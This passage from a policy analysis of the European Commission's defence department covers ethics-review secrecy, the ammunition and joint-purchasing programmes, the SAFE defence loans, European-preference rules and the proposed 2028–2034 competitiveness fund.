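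The experts' names are secret by law. The Commission argues that publishing them would expose the experts to pressure and reveal their defence expertise, which could undermine their security credentials. That is a reasonable argument for withholding names, but a much weaker one for withholding an anonymous summary of the conditions that reviewers impose, even if some details had to stay classified.

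Secrecy also prevents outsiders from spotting experts with conflicts of interest, so the Commission has to do it. Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, examined how well it did so for all the fund's experts, including the ethics reviewers. In her December 2024 *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts*, she found that officials relied largely on what experts declared and did not systematically check their investments or family ties. She inspected nine internal notes on possible conflicts that experts had declared. Only two recorded a full assessment, though the Commission had taken the expert off the proposal in all nine cases. Her inquiry did not cover the outcomes of the ethics screening.

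The Commission replied that its procedures were already stricter than in other EU programmes, but it accepted her suggestion of fuller declarations. In *Information from the Commission regarding the suggestions for improvement*, it promised to ask experts whether they have relatives with links to the defence industry and whether they invest directly in defence companies, but not how much they have invested. DEFEND-S, the department's evaluation software, is to compare the answers automatically with the companies in each proposal.

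None of this clarifies what "meaningful human control" requires. Turek suggests that the fund's officials join international discussions on autonomous weapons and explain how they apply the test. The Commission gave a hint in one reply to Parliament, saying that in EPIIC pilots will always supervise the crewed and uncrewed aircraft under their responsibility. But a pilot can supervise several drones without approving each shot, and the Commission has not explained whether that would meet the test.

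## From research grants to ammunition, joint purchasing and loans

Until 2022 the department's defence work consisted of grants for research and development, which take years to produce anything an army can use. Ukraine needed shells immediately. Its forces fired 6,000 to 8,000 a day in 2022, according to the European Court of Auditors. EU factories made 300,000 to 400,000 in the whole year, enough to supply Ukraine for five to ten weeks.

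In March 2023 governments set a target of sending Ukraine a million shells within twelve months. They planned to donate from their stocks, order more together and help manufacturers expand. The European Peace Facility reimbursed the donations, and by the end of the year DG DEFIS had one new programme for joint orders and another for factories.

### Grants for factories and joint orders

ASAP, the Act in Support of Ammunition Production, pays manufacturers to increase their output. Its budget was €500 million. In March 2024 the Commission selected 31 projects for explosives, powder, shells, missiles and testing.

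Member states delivered the millionth round to Ukraine in November 2024, eight months late. The delay is weak evidence of how well ASAP worked, because the Commission chose ASAP's projects in the month the deadline expired. European production has grown since, but governments have also ordered much more ammunition, so companies would probably have expanded somewhat without the grants.

EDIRPA, the programme for joint purchasing, had a budget of €300 million. Governments that buy weapons together first have to agree on a specification, a timetable and a contract, and the grants are meant to offset difficulties like these. In November 2024 the Commission selected five joint purchases, covering ammunition, air and missile defence, and the replacement of old equipment. Twenty member states take part, with an average of six participants in each purchase.

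For both programmes, the department writes the calls, ranks the proposals and prepares the grant agreements, much as it does for the European Defence Fund. The Internal Audit Service examined this work in 2025. It found the controls adequate overall and made no critical or very important recommendations, as the European Commission reported in June 2026. The service may also have made less serious recommendations, which the Commission doesn't publish.

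The auditors' one reservation about EDIRPA was that applicants had not always shown specifically why they needed EU money to overcome the obstacles to buying together, particularly when a grant applied retroactively. If governments had already decided on a joint purchase, the grant only made it cheaper for them. EDIRPA exists to bring about purchases that would not otherwise happen, so this matters more than the auditors' mild grading suggests.

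### EDIP

The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) follows both emergency programmes and has €1.5 billion for 2026 and 2027. It extends production grants beyond ammunition and sets aside €240 million for joint purchases by member states and Norway. It also helps small suppliers invest. Its Ukraine Support Instrument has €300 million to modernise Ukraine's arms industry.

EDIP contains rules as well as grants. Governments can set up a joint legal body to manage equipment from development to retirement, and a new board will monitor shortages in the supply chain. The Commission can also propose large "European defence projects of common interest". In July 2026, after asking governments what interested them, it proposed five: drones and defences against them, maritime and seabed defence, space, air and missile defence, and security on the EU's eastern flank. With ASAP, the department helped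 companies make more of what armies were already ordering. These projects give it some influence over what Europe builds next, although the Court of Auditors had warned that EDIP's €1.5 billion budget might be too small for the programme's aims.

### How the SAFE loans work

Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which the Council adopted in May 2025, offers governments up to €150 billion in loans for weapons and ammunition. That is about twenty times the size of the European Defence Fund. The Commission borrows the money on the financial markets and lends it to governments, so countries that normally pay higher interest than the EU save money. Germany, which can borrow cheaply on its own, did not apply.

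To apply for a loan, a government sends the Commission a national investment plan. According to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*, the Commission has up to two months to assess the plan, and the Council then has four weeks to approve the loan. The government can take up to 45 years to repay it, with no principal due for the first ten. It can receive up to 15% of the loan in advance and the rest as it meets agreed milestones.

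Portugal, for example, submitted its plan on 29 November 2025. On 11 February 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) approved a loan of up to €5.84 billion, including an advance of €876 million. That took 74 days, whereas the department needed 176 days just to evaluate proposals in the fund's 2023 round. The Commission had only 19 national plans to assess and did not have to choose between hundreds of rival consortia.

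The Court of Auditors names DG DEFIS as the manager of SAFE within the Commission, so the department presumably does most of the judging of whether a plan meets the defence conditions. The budget department raises the money, as it does for the EU's other loans. Kubilius and Serafin, the budget commissioner, jointly signed the agreements with Lithuania and Belgium, according to Großwald's *SAFE* (2026), a country-by-country record of the loans.

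### What governments have borrowed and bought

Poland received the first payment on 29 May 2026 (Eunews, 2026). By 29 October the Commission had approved loans for all 19 participating countries, signed agreements with 16 and paid almost €13.5 billion to 11 of them (The Brussels Times, *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine*, 2026). In early November the Council still had to approve the revised plans of Italy and Hungary. France received €2.3 billion on 4 December (The Brussels Times, *EU injects €2.3b into France’s defence as first step in €15b plan*, 2026), bringing the known total to about €16 billion, or slightly more than a tenth of the scheme. These payments are all advances, so the Commission has yet to show how strictly it will apply the milestones.

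After the first round, €21.3 billion was left over. Hungary's new government reduced its request from about €16.2 billion to €5.4 billion, and Italy cut its own from €14.9 billion to about €8 billion. These cuts account for nearly €18 billion, and no country had requested the rest.

The purchases so far look more national than the scheme's aims suggest. Poland, the largest borrower with €43.7 billion, had signed contracts worth about €28 billion by September, 94% of it with Polish industry. Romania gave its largest order, worth €5.7 billion, to the German company Rheinmetall for armoured vehicles, air defence and ships. Portugal is spending €3.9 billion, two thirds of its loan, on three Italian frigates.

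The timetable encouraged this, because governments buying alone had to sign their contracts by 30 May 2026, while those buying together could sign later. Großwald dates the first joint order under a SAFE framework to 11 September, when Poland ordered about PLN 3 billion (roughly €700 million) of Piorun anti-aircraft missiles, with Lithuania, Latvia and Norway to follow. More joint orders should come, but much of the money has already gone to national purchases, and some of it strengthens the national champions whose dominance the department was meant to reduce. The scheme may still deliver weapons quickly, since everything it pays for has to arrive by 2030.

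### European preference

Between the start of the full-scale war and June 2023, 78% of member states' defence purchases came from outside the EU, and 63% came from the United States alone. The EU's answer is "European preference", a set of rules that reserve most of its defence money for suppliers in the EU and associated countries. The rules cover who can take part, where components come from and who controls the design.

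| Programme | Limit on components from outside | Control over the design |
|---|---|---|
| European Defence Fund | None specified | No outside restrictions on the results |
| ASAP | None specified | No support for products under outside restrictions |
| EDIRPA | 35% of component costs | No general requirement |
| SAFE | 35% of component costs | Freedom to change the design, for certain products only |
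| EDIP | 35% of component costs | Freedom to change the design, with an exception for ammunition and missiles until 2033 |

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein count as insiders under all five programmes, and Ukraine counts as one under the European Defence Fund, SAFE and EDIP. Canada has negotiated its own access to SAFE.

Suppose the components of an air-defence system cost €100 million. Under SAFE, up to €35 million worth could come from the United States. Even within that limit, a European army may need an American company's permission to fit a new radar or missile if that company controls the design. The rule on design therefore protects Europe's freedom to make such changes, which the 35% limit alone does not.

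Both rules have drawbacks. Many governments bought from outside Europe in 2022 and 2023 because they thought European industry lacked capacity and would take longer to deliver. The Court of Auditors warns that strict rules on origin can delay purchases and raise prices when armies need equipment most urgently. In October 2026 Poland asked the Commission to allow American, Turkish and Korean equipment when NATO's top commander or secretary general identifies a critical need on the eastern flank. The request is understandable for a country on that flank, but an exception for urgent needs could cover a large share of what Europe buys, which would give European companies less reason to expand.

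The department may also find the 35% limit hard to check. Under EDIRPA and EDIP, the Commission can pay when recipients meet agreed conditions or deliver results, without looking at their actual costs. This saves paperwork, but the limit is a share of costs, so checking it still requires cost data. Much of the evidence is also classified.

### Why the EU uses industrial law

The EU passed ASAP, EDIRPA and EDIP as laws on industry and the internal market, so they needed only a qualified majority of governments rather than the unanimity usual in defence policy. Parliament also had to agree.

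Hungary showed in 2026 why other governments value this route. It held up a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine by vetoing a budgetary step that needed unanimity, and by 8 March it was demanding €16 billion from SAFE in return for lifting its veto, according to Großwald. The Commission froze Hungary's SAFE request. The new government that took office in May reviewed the request for corruption risks and then reduced it. A majority vote would have removed Hungary's leverage over the Ukraine loan. But the freeze showed that the Commission can hold back a SAFE loan during a political dispute, even though the rules give it two months to assess a plan.

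Some object on grounds of national sovereignty that governments should not be outvoted on defence decisions, which can put soldiers' lives at risk. This objection has limited force against these programmes, because governments still choose their own weapons and none has to borrow, but it is stronger when applied to the financial risk. The EU budget guarantees the SAFE loans without setting money aside for losses, and the Court of Auditors warns that a default could lead to extra contributions from member states. Germany, which did not need or receive a loan, could therefore have to help cover another country's.

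The Council adopted SAFE alone under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it approve economic measures during serious difficulties by qualified majority and without a vote in Parliament. Parliament supported the loans but objected to being excluded, and in August 2025 it challenged the use of this article before the Court of Justice. The case has not stopped the Commission from signing agreements and paying out.

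Parliament and the Council passed ASAP in under three months in 2023, which suggests that an urgent law doesn't have to bypass Parliament. But they took about 21 months to pass EDIP, and governments that wanted weapons delivered by 2030 could not be sure that SAFE would pass as quickly as ASAP.

### Who decides what Europe needs

The EU still has no joint defence plan, despite the department's funding. EU governments mostly identify their own needs and look for overlaps afterwards, whereas NATO sets targets centrally and divides them among its members. The EU's 2023 Capability Development Plan lists 22 priorities. The Commission and the High Representative named nine priority areas in 2025, and the Commission proposed its five large projects in 2026. The EEAS's military staff is preparing a classified yearly overview of gaps, but this process was not yet formal in July 2026.

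Under SAFE, the Commission can check whether a national plan meets the conditions for a loan, but it has no agreed European plan against which to judge whether the 19 national plans add up to what Europe needs. Several countries could buy similar vehicles while all of them neglect air-to-air refuelling, for which Europe depends heavily on outsiders. The Court of Auditors named weak planning as a risk in 2019, before the department existed.

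The agency and the EEAS are better placed to assess military needs, because they work directly with defence ministries and armed forces. But the department can offer ministries money, and priorities with EU funding tend to attract more attention. In October 2025 the European Council, where heads of state and government meet, called for a stronger agency that could fully exercise its role in developing, researching and acquiring military capabilities. This looks like an attempt to keep governments in control of planning as the Commission's budget grows. The agency and the department also depend on each other, since the agency manages some of the fund's projects. Relations with the EEAS are harder to judge. The June 2026 reports of the Commission taking power from the EEAS concern foreign policy as a whole, and show a struggle over influence more clearly than a dispute over any particular weapon.

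Governments have also resisted the Commission over the €21.3 billion left in SAFE. Kubilius hoped the money would go to joint projects with Ukraine, and Euronews' *Brussels hopes its defence loans may help plug Ukraine’s budget hole* (2026) described similar hopes in the Commission. Poland's defence ministry replied that the Commission had no mandate to make countries use it that way. The call for applications in October encouraged cooperation with Ukraine but did not require it.

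Nine countries had applied for a total of €12.1 billion by 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU’s Security Action plan* (2026). They want to spend about three quarters on their own forces and the rest on cooperation with Ukraine. Poland had not applied, although it said in September that it would ask for other countries' unused money. The requests leave about €9 billion unclaimed, so the Commission will probably not have to choose between national needs and Ukraine in this round. It was due to announce provisional allocations by mid-December.

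### Overlaps, staff and audit rights

Responsibilities also overlap inside the Commission. DG DEFIS is at the centre of the Commission's defence work, but three other departments work on moving troops and equipment across Europe, and the regional policy department is involved when governments redirect regional funds to defence. Governments have redirected an estimated €20.6 billion from other EU funds to defence objectives in the 2021–2027 period, nearly twice the €11.3 billion in the dedicated defence programmes.

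The department had 286 staff in January 2026, up by more than a third from 209 in 2023, but still only 0.9% of the Commission's workforce. Over roughly the same period it took on ASAP, EDIRPA, SAFE and EDIP in addition to the fund. The Court of Auditors warns that the added work may strain financial controls and the monitoring of results. It has suggested giving more projects to the European Defence Agency and OCCAR. This would ease the department's workload but also make the agency more important to the programmes it competes with.

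The Court can audit all the department's programmes, including SAFE, because the EU budget pays for or guarantees them. It does not have the right to audit every body involved in EU defence, and other auditors examine money that governments provide outside the budget. The Court wants to become the external auditor of all bodies that carry out EU policies. Even where it has access, it may be able to publish little because the information is classified. Moving defence spending into the department's programmes brings that spending under the Court's audit and usually under Parliament's control as well. SAFE is a partial exception, because Parliament had no vote on creating it.

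### The 2028–2034 budget

The European Defence Fund takes more than a year from the closing date for applications to a signed grant, which is a long time for a company making drones. The Commission has proposed AGILE, a separate programme of fast grants for defence innovation. It also plans to move most of the department's grant programmes into a new European Competitiveness Fund from 2028.

The new competitiveness fund would absorb the European Defence Fund, ASAP, EDIRPA and part of EDIP, so that one programme could support a product from research to purchase. The Commission proposed around €125 billion for resilience and security, the defence industry and space, slightly more than half of the fund's €234 billion. It has not specified how much of this would go to defence.

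In *Opinion 01/2026* (2026), the European Court of Auditors warned that the proposed competitiveness fund would have complex governance and unclear accountability, partly because the Commission wants several advisory bodies but has not explained what each would do. EUobserver reported that the auditors found the proposal too vague to show whether it would address the EU's problems. The fund would also rely heavily on payments that are not linked to costs. When the EU used this method for its pandemic recovery fund, some targets were unclear and the Commission did not collect the cost data needed to measure efficiency.

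The proposal would also make the yearly work programmes more important. Under EDIP and SAFE, the law sets the 35% limit on outside components. The competitiveness fund would have only a general article on European preference, and each work programme could set its own limits and rules on design. The department could then adapt the rules to a shortage of missiles, for example, without waiting for a new law. But companies would find it harder to plan investments, and Parliament would have less say over the rules.

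Governments support the new fund in principle and hoped to finish negotiating by the end of 2026, but they disagree about its budget. On 13 October the Irish presidency of the Council proposed a draft that cut the defence and space share from €130 billion to €113 billion, according to Großwald, which uses a slightly higher starting figure than the auditors. Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, called the cut unacceptable. Even €113 billion would be more than four times what the EU set aside for its defence and space programmes in 2021–2027, although the new total also covers other kinds of security.
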